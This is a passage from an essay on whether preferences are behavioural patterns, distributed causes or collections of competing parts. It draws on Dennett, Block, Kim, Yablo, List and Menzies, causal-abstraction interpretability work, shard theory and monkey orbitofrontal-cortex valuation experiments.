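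Guala includes such systems by describing preferences more abstractly. He compares preference with force in physics and fitness in biology. Gravity and electromagnetism are both forces but need different theories, and he expects the preferences of people and of committees to need different theories too. Psychologists explain how people acquire their preferences, while choice theorists use those preferences to explain what people do.

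The dispositional account differs from Samuelson's proposal to identify preference with observed choice. He needed only the simple rule that someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. But as Guala notes, his method assumed that consumers know everything relevant about the goods. Tony and Vincent both went to Bella Napoli, but Tony would have gone to Vesuvio if he had thought it was open. On the dispositional account, their preferences differ, even if the difference never shows in their choices.

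Many economists hold only that choices are evidence of preferences, which Guala finds more reasonable, though it leaves open what the choices are evidence of. In practice, an observer also can't infer people's preferences or their beliefs without already knowing the other. Someone who takes the intentional stance deals with this by fitting both to many choices at once.

### Does a disposition only restate the behaviour?

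*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defines behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs merely re-describe people's dispositions to behave. A critic can say that dispositional accounts are behaviourist in this sense, and no more informative than the doctor's explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If "she prefers trains" only means that she tends to take trains, it can't explain why she tends to take them.

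Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a condition under which attributing a want adds to an explanation of behaviour. He describes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Saying that it wants food adds nothing, since one stimulus and one movement already cover every case. Another animal gets food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells. In each case it does something likely to get it food in surroundings of that kind, but no single chemical or physical mechanism covers just these cases. Saying that this animal wants food groups these cases together and supports predictions, such as that it will find some way to go after a nearby rabbit. Bennett calls this the unity condition. He uses it against Dennett's willingness to say that a thermostat wants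 the room to be at 65 degrees, because a single simple mechanism accounts for everything the thermostat does.

The condition also casts doubt on whether the chess program *wants* its queen out. On Cummins's sketch, if the opponent shut the queen in, the program would presumably look for some other aggressive move rather than another way to free it. The program would then have a stable tendency to bring its queen out without having that as a goal, just as the rat that keeps running to the old spot has a habit. Chandler defends "wants" by counting an outcome as a tacit desire if a behaviour has the function of bringing it about and no inner state represents it. On this account, a fungus that strangles roundworms when they rub against it wants to kill them, although it fails Bennett's condition. Chandler assumes that the program's designers meant it to bring its queen out early. But Dennett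 heard the early queen mentioned as a criticism of the program, and on Cummins's sketch it was a side effect of two rules about other things.

A want might group episodes of behaviour well and still cause none of them. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett replies that anyone who has found such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, and can test it by changing things and seeing what happens. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd far better than its colour or lettering does, which is good evidence that meaning affects what people do. But the sign works by giving each reader a belief, and the example doesn't show that this belief is only a pattern in the reader's behaviour.

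### Block's lookup table

The American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that good behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He was arguing against the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. In Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, programmers list everything a judge could type at the start of a one-hour test and write one sensible reply to each message, of the sort that Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles would give. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and carry on until the hour is filled. The list is finite because people can type only so fast. During the test, the machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would do as well as Aunt Bubbles, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a jukebox", since the programmers thought of every clever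 remark in advance.

A table that matches the three-part chooser needs only four entries. It picks A from {A, B}, A from {A, C}, C from {B, C} and A from {A, B, C}. Nobody could tell the two apart by offering them options, and the ranking A over C over B summarises the table's choices as well as it does the chooser's. With twenty options, a three-part chooser could use sixty scores, one per option in each part, while a table would need 1,048,555 entries, one for every menu of two or more options.

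The two systems respond differently to internal changes. If an engineer lowers A's total in the chooser from 9 to 7.5, the chooser picks C both from the pair A and C and from all three options. If the engineer instead changes the table's entry for that pair to C, the table still picks A from all three. This is because the chooser uses A's total for both choices, while the table has a separate entry for each.

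One reply is that Block's machine is far too big to exist. Dennett makes the related point that we could not think if our brains were as uniform as jelly, so behaviour does put limits on what is inside. Block answers that a definition of intelligence has to be right about possible machines as well as actual ones. The reply about size is weaker still for preferences, since anyone could build the table with four entries.

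Bennett's unity condition doesn't exclude the table either, because each entry works separately and only the preference groups the choices together. A more promising reply concerns where the entries came from. The table's four entries, if filled in at random, would match some ranking a quarter of the time, but with twenty options the chance would be almost zero. So if a large table fits a ranking, its makers almost certainly used that ranking to fill it in, and their ranking explains its choices. Egan's robot, whose limbs Martians controlled, had no beliefs or desires of its own for a similar reason.

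Defenders of the pattern view can also accept that the table has a preference. Intelligence may require a certain kind of processing, but preference might not, and Guala's account allows very different mechanisms to underlie the same preference. In reply to the charge of chauvinism, Block says he objects to his machine because the way it works is unintelligent, not because it works differently from people. A critic could similarly object that the table never compares its options.

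Dennett could partly agree with that critic. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he rejects the label "behaviourist" and says that a theory of mind must explain what happens in the brain, among other things. Bennett quotes him as accepting that evidence of a much too simple mechanism would count against ascribing beliefs and desires. But if examining the inside of the table can show that it has no preference, a stable pattern of choice is not enough for having one.

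### Prediction without a mechanism

The pattern view fully supports only one of the three senses of "explains", which is prediction. For example, someone who has heard the designer's remark can prepare to chase the queen.

The view also supports some claims about what would have happened otherwise. A dispositional account covers what the traveller would do in other circumstances, so it correctly implies that her dislike of flying doesn't explain her journey. It is harder to say what would happen if the preference itself were different, because nobody can change a pattern directly. A programmer can't edit the chess program's preference for bringing its queen out early. If she reduces the weight it puts on aggressive moves, the queen will probably stay back longer, but the program will also play its other pieces less aggressively. Such a change doesn't isolate the preference in the way that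 Hitchcock and Woodward require. Whether anyone can isolate a preference depends on how the system works, so the view supports this stronger kind of explanation only for some systems.

The view doesn't try to describe how a choice comes about, and Dennett intends this. In his 1988 review of Fodor's *Psychosemantics*, he objects that the usefulness of talking about beliefs and desires doesn't establish that they are inner causes. He also thinks that people who study only the mechanism can miss a regularity, the theme of his fable *Two Black Boxes* (1992). But the rival program's designer would need to examine the code to fix its play, because the remark about the queen identifies the fault but not the rules that produce it.

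## The view that the distributed state is itself a cause

Supporters of the third position think that a state spread over many parts can itself cause a choice. The chess program's rules settle every move it makes, but in their view this doesn't show that a preference of the whole causes nothing whenever a system's parts produce all its behaviour.

### The exclusion problem

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument against causes of this kind. Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* introduces it with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel, in which a boy stands above his town at dawn and gives it orders. Windows light up when he points at them, and the courthouse clock strikes when he tells it to. His orders cause none of this. The clock's wheels, for instance, would have made it strike anyway. This judgement rests on the exclusion principle, the principle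 that if other factors already guarantee an outcome, anything distinct from them is irrelevant to it.

The principle has a stranger consequence for Douglas's own finger. Events in his nerves and muscles guarantee that the finger will move, so if his decision to point is distinct from those events, it is as irrelevant to the movement as his orders are to the clock.

Kim's opponents, non-reductive physicalists, say that mental states cause behaviour and can't change without a physical change. They deny that a mental state is identical to any physical state, because many different physical states can realise it (be ways of having it). On their view, when Jennie eats a peach (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*), her action has a mental cause as well as a sufficient physical one. Kim thought that the physical cause leaves the mental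 one no causal role. He did not think that this argument needed a special theory of causation. In a passage quoted in Beakley's *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (2002), he wrote that the problem arises from "the very notion of causal explanation".

The same argument applies to the three-part chooser. Its nine scores and the rule for combining them guarantee that it takes A, so its preference for A seems to have nothing left to cause. We could avoid this problem by identifying the preference with this set of scores, but a chooser with different scores could rank the options the same way, and it would be odd to deny that the two share a preference.

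### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990), in *Program Explanation*, accept that the parts produce the result but argue that the higher-level state can still explain it. In their well-known example, a sealed flask cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature breaks no bonds, but it makes it practically certain that some molecule will, so the flask would have cracked even if that one had missed. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that a suitable electronic process takes place without being a step in it.

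In the chooser, A's lead over the other options programs for the choice of A. Someone who knows only the nine scores can work out that the system took A. Explaining the choice by the preference adds that many other sets of scores would have had the same result, which that person may not realise.

This answer is modest because it makes the preference relevant to the choice without claiming that the preference produces it. It also needs a further condition. In the traveller's case, her dislike of flying was enough to ensure that she would take the train, but she took it because of her employer's rule. A program explanation therefore has to require that the process the preference ensures is the one that actually took place. Jackson and Pettit can add this requirement, but the traveller's case shows that ensuring an outcome isn't enough to explain it.

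### Proportionality

Yablo gave a bolder answer in 1992. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his story of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet shade guarantees the peck, so the exclusion principle implies that the target's redness is irrelevant, which is plainly wrong. Yablo holds that the red colour caused the peck and that the scarlet shade, strictly speaking, did not, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

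He argues that red and scarlet don't compete, because being red is part of being scarlet, much as driving home is part of speeding home. He thinks mental states are similarly part of the physical states that realise them. A whole does not make its parts irrelevant, so a brain state does not make the desire it realises irrelevant.

The other step is a test for choosing between them. One candidate cause *screens off* another from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet from Sophie's peck. Yablo requires that no part of a cause screens it off, and that the cause screens off everything it is part of. A cause that meets both conditions is *proportional*, meaning that it includes everything required for the effect and nothing more.

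Yablo borrows another example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there, and it would still have jumped if a different brain state had realised this desire. Quine doubted that anatomists could ever describe what all the possible brain states have in common. Ramsey and colleagues had a similar doubt about networks that store the same belief, and concluded that no general law covers the believers. Quine and Yablo instead treat the variety of the brain states as a reason to cite the desire, since only the desire groups them together.

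Critics have attacked both steps. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues that, on two common accounts of the mind, mental properties are not related to physical ones as red is to scarlet. The chooser fits Yablo's picture well, because it follows from arithmetic alone that scores of 5, 0 and 4 for A are one way of having a total of nine. But whether a pattern of firing in a brain realises a particular desire may depend on much more than the pattern, such as how the neurons connect to the rest of the brain.

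Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that a mental state can be a cause without being proportional to its effect. Suppose that on some other journey the traveller is free to choose, and takes the train because she detests flying. A mild dislike would have been enough. Her detestation is then stronger than it had to be, but it would be strange to say that it did not cause her to take the train. Tiehen concludes that it is better not to treat mental states and the physical states that realise them as competing causes. If he is right, proportionality helps us decide which cause to cite, not whether a state is a cause.

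### The variable that makes the difference

According to the interventionist account of causation, causes are potential means of manipulating their effects (Woodward 2007). To find out what caused a choice, we therefore ask which changes would have altered it. In the chooser, the three parts give A scores of 5, 0 and 4. If an engineer moves two of A's points from part 1 to part 2, the scores become 3, 2 and 4. The totals for A, B and C are still 9, 7 and 8, and the system still takes A. If she removes the two points altogether, the totals become 7, 7 and 8, and the system takes C. The choice therefore depends on A's total rather than on how that total is divided among the parts.

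List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), make this idea precise. One property makes a difference to another if, in all relevantly similar situations, the second is present whenever the first is and absent whenever the first is absent. They imagine a drug that cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more. If a patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers, taking at least 150 made the difference. "Exactly 150" is too specific, because 200 would also have cured the patient, and "more than 50" is not specific enough, because 100 would have failed.

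In the same way, A did not need a total of exactly nine to win, since 8.5 would also have been enough with B and C unchanged. The system chose A because A's total was higher than either of the others, which is to say that the system preferred A to both. The order of C and B did not affect this choice, but it would have if A had been unavailable.

An engineer can't change A's total without changing at least one part's score, because the scores settle the total. Although this might seem to break Hitchcock and Woodward's rule that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable meant to explain it, no sensible test can require every score to stay fixed while the total changes. A better test is to reach the same total in several ways. The engineer can remove two of A's points from part 1, two from part 3, or one from each. In all three cases, A's total is seven and the system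 takes C.

List and Menzies use a real case that Woodward had discussed. Richard Andersen's group recorded the activity of single neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate. List and Menzies argue that if a monkey had not had the exact sequence it did, it would have had another that realised the same intention, and would have made the same reach. They conclude that the intention caused the reach and the exact sequence of firing did not. The higher-level cause then excludes the lower-level one, which is the reverse of Kim's exclusion.

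The recordings support only part of this. They show that average firing rates carry information about what a monkey is about to do. To show that the behaviour depends on the rate rather than the exact timing, researchers would have to change the timing while keeping the rate the same, as the engineer does when she moves points between parts.

### Two black boxes

After hearing Kim speak on this subject at Harvard in 1990, Dennett wrote a fable in reply. A long wire connects two large black boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Over billions of trials, scientists find that pressing *a* always makes the red light flash and pressing *b* always makes the green one flash. The amber light never comes on. Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits through the wire, rather than the simple signal the scientists expected, such as one pulse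 for *a* and two for *b*.

The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer. They can trace and understand every step from a string's arrival to the flash of a light. But they can't tell by looking at a new string which light it will turn on, and they can't say what all the strings that turn on the red light have in common. When they change a few bits of a string, the amber light almost always comes on.

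The builders, Al and Bo, then explain how the boxes work. Each had spent years filling a database with truths about the world. Button *a* makes Al's machine pick a sentence that is true according to its database and send it to Bo's machine in English. Bo's machine translates the sentence into its own programming language and checks it against its own database. The light is red if the sentence comes out true, green if it comes out false, and amber if the string isn't a proper English sentence. The scientists can now turn on the red light whenever they like, for example by typing "Houses are bigger than peanuts".

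This is another case of difference-making, since replacing one true sentence with another leaves the light red, but replacing it with a false one turns it green. The exact bits, like the scarlet of Sophie's target, are too specific to make the difference. Dennett uses the fable to answer critics who thought that, on his account of real patterns, what a belief is about has no effect on behaviour. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* similarly defends his view, arguing that beliefs and desires can have a causal influence without being states of the brain.

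Dennett admits that some hopelessly complicated description in terms of bits alone would pick out exactly the red strings. Since truth and that description apply to the same strings, neither experiments with strings nor proportionality can give a reason to prefer one to the other. Dennett argues for truth because it is compact and lets even a child produce new red strings. That is a good reason to use truth in an explanation, but it doesn't show that truth is the real cause. The same difficulty arises for the chooser, since one could in principle describe every combination of scores on which A wins. But a complete list of those combinations is hardly a rival to the preference, because it specifies the same condition at much greater length.

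### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study artificial neural networks are in much the same position as Dennett's scientists. They can read every number in a network and still not understand why it gives the answers it does. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what happens inside such a network, and they answer by turning the interventionist idea into an exact test.

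The test compares two causal models. The low-level model *L* contains the network's units, while the high-level model *H* contains the few variables of the algorithm. A mapping τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*. For suitable inputs *x* and interventions *i*, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(*L*ᵢ(*x*)) = *H*_τ(*i*)(τ(*x*)).

A researcher can change the network, let it run and translate the result, or she can translate first and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. Both methods should give the same answer. For the chooser, *L* contains the nine scores, *H* contains the three totals, and τ adds up each option's scores. Moving two of A's points between parts changes nothing in *H*, and the choice stays the same. Removing those two points lowers A's total to seven, and both models give C.

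The lookup table that makes the same choices fails this test, because nothing in it corresponds to A's total. An interventionist can therefore say that the chooser has a preference that causes its choices but the table doesn't. Someone who thinks a stable pattern of choice is enough for a preference can't easily say this.

In practice, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, and on another, the source. They then rerun the base input with some of the network's activations set to the values they had on the source input. They make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. The two outputs rarely agree on every swap, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which they do. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this proportion to measure how faithful an algorithm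 is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes work on large networks as a search for approximate abstraction.

Early versions of this method assumed that each variable of the algorithm had its own group of units. A two-unit network shows why that assumption is too strict. Let *v* be how much a system values some option, and *n* be how noisy its surroundings are. One unit holds *v* + *n* and the other holds *v* − *n*. If *v* is 3 and *n* is 1, the units hold 4 and 2. Neither unit alone determines *v*, since the first would also hold 4 if *v* were 1 and *n* were 3.

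Suppose a researcher wants to raise *v* to 5, and has a source input on which *v* is 5 and *n* is 2, so that the units read 7 and 3. If she copies only the first unit's value, the units read 7 and 2, which makes *v* 4.5 and *n* 2.5. She has changed both quantities and given neither its source value. But *v* is half the sum of the two units, and *n* is half their difference, so she can calculate both quantities, replace *v* with 5, keep *n* at 1 and convert back. This changes both units, to 6 and 4, while changing only *v* of the two quantities.

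A value can thus be functionally discrete even though every unit that stores it also stores something else. But the example doesn't refute what Ramsey and colleagues claimed about Network A. Two units can store two quantities that vary independently, but not three. Network A had only four hidden units for its sixteen propositions, and when a network stores more items than it has units, changing one item may unavoidably disturb others.

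Geometrically, the researcher has read the two units along axes rotated by 45 degrees. In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, look for it with distributed alignment search, which starts with some rotation of the activations and adjusts it little by little until swaps along the new axes have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Restricting the search to rotations matters because the test provably becomes trivial when mappings are unrestricted.

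A two-unit network that decides whether two inputs are both true illustrates the idea. It answers correctly every time. Researchers compared it with an algorithm for the same task by copying the first unit's value from a run on "true, true" into a run on "false, true". After the equivalent swap, the algorithm answered true, but the network answered false. They differed because the network stored the two inputs along axes turned by 20 degrees from its units, not because it failed to follow the algorithm. Once the researchers undid this rotation, the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap.

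They also trained a larger network on a task from psychology. It receives two pairs of items and has to decide whether either both pairs match or neither does. The search found places in the network for "the first two match" and "the last two match", and the results of swaps there agreed with the algorithm every time. The researchers could not break these down into separate records of the four items, so the network did represent the relations. In a language model doing a different task, swaps also agreed with the algorithm every time, but the supposed record of a relation between two words turned out to be a record of each word. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to the language model Alpaca.

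A perfect score for a variable called "prefers A to B" could be misleading in the same way. The system might store separate values for A and B and compare them only later, rather than storing the comparison itself. Either way, the swap changes the choice, so the preference makes a difference. But an engineer who wants to change the preference would need to know which the system stores, since lowering A's value would also affect how A compares with C.

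### When the way a preference is realised matters

Whether the preference or its realisation makes the difference depends on the effect. Suppose the engineer connects the chooser to a lamp that lights only when part 1 gives A exactly five points. The chooser's preference for A explains why it took A but not why the lamp came on, because with scores of 3, 2 and 4 it would still prefer A but the lamp would stay off. List and Menzies describe a similar case, in which a pigeon pecks only at crimson. The target's being crimson, rather than its being red, causes the peck.

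They also prove that the preference and its realisation can both make a difference. This happens when every relevantly similar case with the preference leads to the choice, but the choice would not occur if something else realised the preference. For example, if the chooser jammed unless A's scores were exactly 5, 0 and 4, and nothing in its normal surroundings ever disturbed those scores, it would take A both because it preferred A and because A's scores were divided in that way. The exclusion principle therefore holds for some systems and not for others, and one has to examine a system to find out whether it holds there.

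Two choosers that make the same choices when intact can choose differently when damaged. If the engineer moves all five of part 1's points for A to part 2, A still has nine points and the chooser still takes A. If part 2 then fails, the altered chooser has totals of 4 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, so it takes C, while the original would still have taken A. The two choosers have the same preference, and it explains what they do while all their parts are working. Only the division of the scores explains why one of them changes its choice when part 2 fails.

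A total can also be the wrong variable. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which for simplicity they treat as the sum of two kinds. If one kind raises the risk of heart disease and the other lowers it, the effect of raising the total depends on which kind is raised. The chooser would have a similar problem if no part could contribute more than five points to an option. Moving three of A's points from part 1 to part 3 would make A's scores 2, 0 and 7, but the 7 would count as 5. A would then lose to C by seven to eight, although its scores still added up to nine. Defining A's total as the sum of the points that count would solve this problem. But if each part's influence depended irregularly on all the others, there might be no summary much simpler than the full list of scores.

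Deciding which situations are relevantly similar also takes some judgement. Without its exact sequence of firing, the monkey might have had a slightly different sequence and the same intention, or no intention to reach at all. List and Menzies assume the former, on the grounds that people expect a causal claim to survive small changes in circumstances. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) criticises their account of proportionality and offers another, closer to Yablo's, on which higher-level properties can still be causes. The dispute matters less for systems that researchers can open and adjust, because they can make both the small change and the large one and report the effect of each.

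### Difference-making and production

Kim replied that by "cause" he meant something that produces its effect, which he thought was a stronger relation than making a difference to it. An account of difference-making might then be right about which facts are worth citing, even if the parts, rather than the distributed state, produce the behaviour.

List and Menzies answer that nobody has made the idea of production clear. If it means only that the cause is enough for the effect in a wide range of circumstances, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant, even though the pill makes no difference to whether he does. Woodward, in *Mechanisms revisited*, adds that accounts of causation modelled on mechanical contact can't replace difference-making even in describing how mechanisms behave. He thinks that information about which changes make a difference, organised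 in space and time, captures much of what is right in those accounts.

But sometimes something also seems to produce an effect without making a difference to it. For example, Alice's desire to send email seems to bring her to the office, even though her other desire would have taken her there anyway. Stich raised this problem for Clark's test, and it also affects the simple definition of difference-making. Interventionists deal with it by holding the other desire fixed, which requires the two desires to be separate variables in an accurate model of Alice. Distributed alignment search is one way to look for such variables.

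Whether the chooser's preference produces its choices may depend on how the chooser works. If an adding circuit sends the totals to a selector, A's total is a signal inside the machine and a step in producing the choice, even by Kim's standard. Another chooser might have a pan for each option. The parts drop weights into the pans, and the heaviest pan closes a switch. No component adds up the weights, and a follower of Kim would say that the individual weights do the pushing. Yet if the engineer moved two of A's points between parts, or removed them, she would get the same results from both machines. Physicists routinely explain a body's acceleration by the net force on it, without looking for a further push besides those of the separate forces. If that is a causal explanation, the lack of a further push is no reason to deny that a preference spread over many parts is a cause.

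## The view that the parts do the explaining

In the chooser made of pans and weights, no component records that A has nine points. A supporter of the fourth position would see no reason to mention the nine, or the preference that goes with it, when the separate weights already account for the choice. Some psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers take a similar view of people. They would describe several competing parts, each active only in some situations, instead of saying what a person prefers.

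### Rivals within one person

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave this idea its best-known form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a collection of simple processes, called agents, none of which has a mind of its own. In his example, a child is playing with blocks. One agent, Builder, adds blocks to a tower, and another, Wrecker, works to knock it down. Both belong to a larger agent, Play, which competes with agents for eating and sleeping. Minsky proposed that a long conflict between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play against its rivals. The child may then leave the blocks and look for food even though she is no hungrier than before. Saying that she now prefers eating to playing would be true, but it would not explain why her preference changed.

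The psychiatrist George Ainslie reached a similar view by studying how people and animals discount delayed rewards. He argued that a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has roughly the value

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per hour, and a man can either stay in bed at six in the morning, which is worth 4 to him, or go running and feel the benefit, worth 10, at eight. At ten the night before, the lie-in has a value of 4/9, or about 0.4, and the run 10/11, or about 0.9, so he plans to run. At six the lie-in is worth the full 4 and the run only 10/3, or about 3.3, so he stays in bed. If each hour of waiting shrank every reward by the same proportion, his preference would never reverse.

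Ainslie treats the two preferences as rival interests within one person. The reversal alone is weak evidence for this, because a single formula produces both preferences. It is better evidence if the man puts his alarm clock on the far side of the room, because he is then taking precautions against a choice he expects to make, much as he might against someone else's.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory (2022) explains how such parts might form. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they take human values to be influences on decisions, or "shards", that particular contexts activate and that rewards have built up. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke. *Shard Theory*, a later post on the subject, retells their example of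 a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, to move around to find it and to work out where it might be. Pope and Turner compare what happens next to bidding. The juice shard adds support to plans that the baby expects to end in juice, and other shards may support other plans. (In the debate about AI, a related view goes by the name of goal reductionism.)

This picture fits how people are inconsistent. Beren, a neuroscience and machine learning researcher, points out in an essay that people often act against the values they profess, hold contradictory values in different situations, and change their values after a conversation. On his account, learning from reward leaves people with a store of behaviours that worked before. These need not be consistent, especially when life is comfortable and rewards put little pressure on people's behaviour. He calls the essay speculative and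 expects many of its details to be wrong.

### What the total hides

The three-part chooser shows why someone might prefer to cite the parts. Two of its three parts score C above A, and A wins only because part 1 favours it so strongly. Someone who saw only the totals would miss this and might conclude that the system mildly prefers A.

Now suppose that different situations activate different parts. An inactive part adds no points, just like a missing one, so the system takes B when part 3 is inactive and C when part 1 is inactive. An observer who thinks the system prefers A will predict both choices wrongly. Another observer could say that its preference changes with the situation, but couldn't explain why. The nine scores explain all these choices.

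The parts also give a shorter description when there are many situations. Describing a chooser with ten parts and three options takes thirty scores, one for each part and option. The parts can be active in 1,023 combinations, and an observer who ignored them might have to record a separate ranking for each combination. By Dennett's test, which favours shorter descriptions, the parts are then the better pattern. But if nearly every situation activated all ten parts, a single ranking would be even shorter and almost as accurate.

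Removing a part to find out what it does can mislead. The chooser's ranking stays the same without part 2, so an engineer might conclude that part 2 has nothing to do with what the system prefers. But when part 3 is inactive, part 2 decides the outcome, since B beats A by seven to five with part 2 and A beats B by five to three without it.

Parts may also lack the convenient labels that Minsky gave them. *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989) describes networks in which one hidden unit is always on when the subject is dogs, while other, "noisy" units follow no recognisable category. The first unit might be called the network's symbol for dogs, yet the network recognises dogs almost as well when that unit is disabled. Disabling the noisy units and keeping only those with clear labels stops the network from working. An explanation that mentioned only the labelled parts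 would leave out much of what produces the behaviour.

### The search for a common currency

Neuroscientists debate a testable version of this question. Many think the brain gives each option a value on one scale, a "common currency", and then compares the values. If they are right, a person's preferences resemble the totals in the chooser with an adding circuit. If not, people may be more like the chooser with pans, or may have nothing that corresponds to a total.

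In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, in monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. The researchers used the monkeys' choices to work out an exchange rate between the juices, such as three drops of one for one drop of the other, which let them put every offer on one scale. Some neurons fired according to the value of an offered juice, and others according to the value of the chosen juice, regardless of which side of the screen the juice was on. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) traces the theory back to older findings, including neurons whose response to a juice's odour weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

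All of this evidence was correlational. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, tested for causation by passing electric currents through the region in three monkeys. In one experiment, two of the monkeys saw two juice offers, one after the other. A current of at least 100 microamps during either offer made them favour the other one (29 sessions with current during the first offer, 25 during the second). The current apparently interfered with valuing the juice on the screen. Current during the second offer, when a monkey could compare the two, also made choices more variable.

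The researchers then tried to raise values instead of disrupting them. They could not stimulate one juice's neurons alone, because the neurons for different juices are mixed together. But each neuron adjusts its firing to the range of values on offer, so stimulating all of them should raise the two juices' values by different amounts when their ranges differ. Suppose the neurons for both juices fire between 0 and 20 times a second, while juice A's values run from 0 to 2 and juice B's from 0 to 10. A current that adds two spikes a second to every neuron is then equivalent to raising A's value by 0.2 and B's by 1, so the monkey should shift towards B.

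In 97 sessions, Ballesta and colleagues applied a 50-microamp current through an electrode while two monkeys looked at both offers. In each monkey, choices tended to shift towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation was moderate, at least 0.34 across the two animals. It also held when the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, and changed only the amounts on offer. This makes it hard to attribute the shift to the electrode's position.

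These experiments are good evidence that signals about each juice's value help to cause the choice, but weaker evidence for a universal currency. In the example above, ten spikes a second would mean a value of 1 for juice A and 5 for juice B, so the brain would have to correct for the range before comparing them. In WashU's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, Padoa-Schioppa suggests that the same circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preferences, probably including whom to marry. The experiments don't test a claim that broad, because the monkeys compared only juices.

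Some human studies do compare very different goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reports that activity in much the same region follows the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces, though it questions whether there is a common currency.

### The case against a currency

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue most fully against this theory in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but deny that it usually chooses that way. Someone looking for an apartment could combine price, area and neighbourhood into one number for each apartment, or they could compare all the apartments on price and consider area only if price didn't settle the choice. Laboratory studies that let people decide what to look at suggest that they prefer to compare options one attribute at a time.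 Someone who chooses this way may even consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of values to the three options fits those preferences.

Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings. In an early study, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A reward's value in a common currency should stay the same whatever the alternative is. Hayden and Niv suspect that such neurons register the result of a comparison rather than the values compared. But neurons that adjust to the range on offer would behave the same way, and Ballesta and colleagues relied on that adjustment, so this finding doesn't favour either theory.

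A neuron's response might also track value by accident. Suppose the neuron responds to each of three rewards at a different, arbitrary strength that serves only to identify it. Those strengths could fall in six orders, two of which match the order of the rewards' values or exactly reverse it, so one such neuron in three would look as if it encoded value. This objection is much weaker against the juice-choice experiments, which varied the amount of each juice over many steps. Hayden and Niv propose a harder test. If the neurons encode value on a common scale, their response to two new stimuli that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should resemble their response to a single stimulus that promises 0.2. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

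They suggest instead that animals often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In one family of algorithms, an action becomes more likely when its result is better than expected and less likely when it is worse. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the strengths of the four tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The system then collects as much juice as it can, but the strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. If the third and fourth actions became unavailable, the system would have no basis for choosing between the first two.

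An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a loss. They then chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to pick the latter, even though it could never bring a reward. This was a mistake if they were comparing values, but it makes sense if they had learned to take one option and leave the other. Each tendency had served them well in the situation where they acquired it, as one would expect from shard theory.

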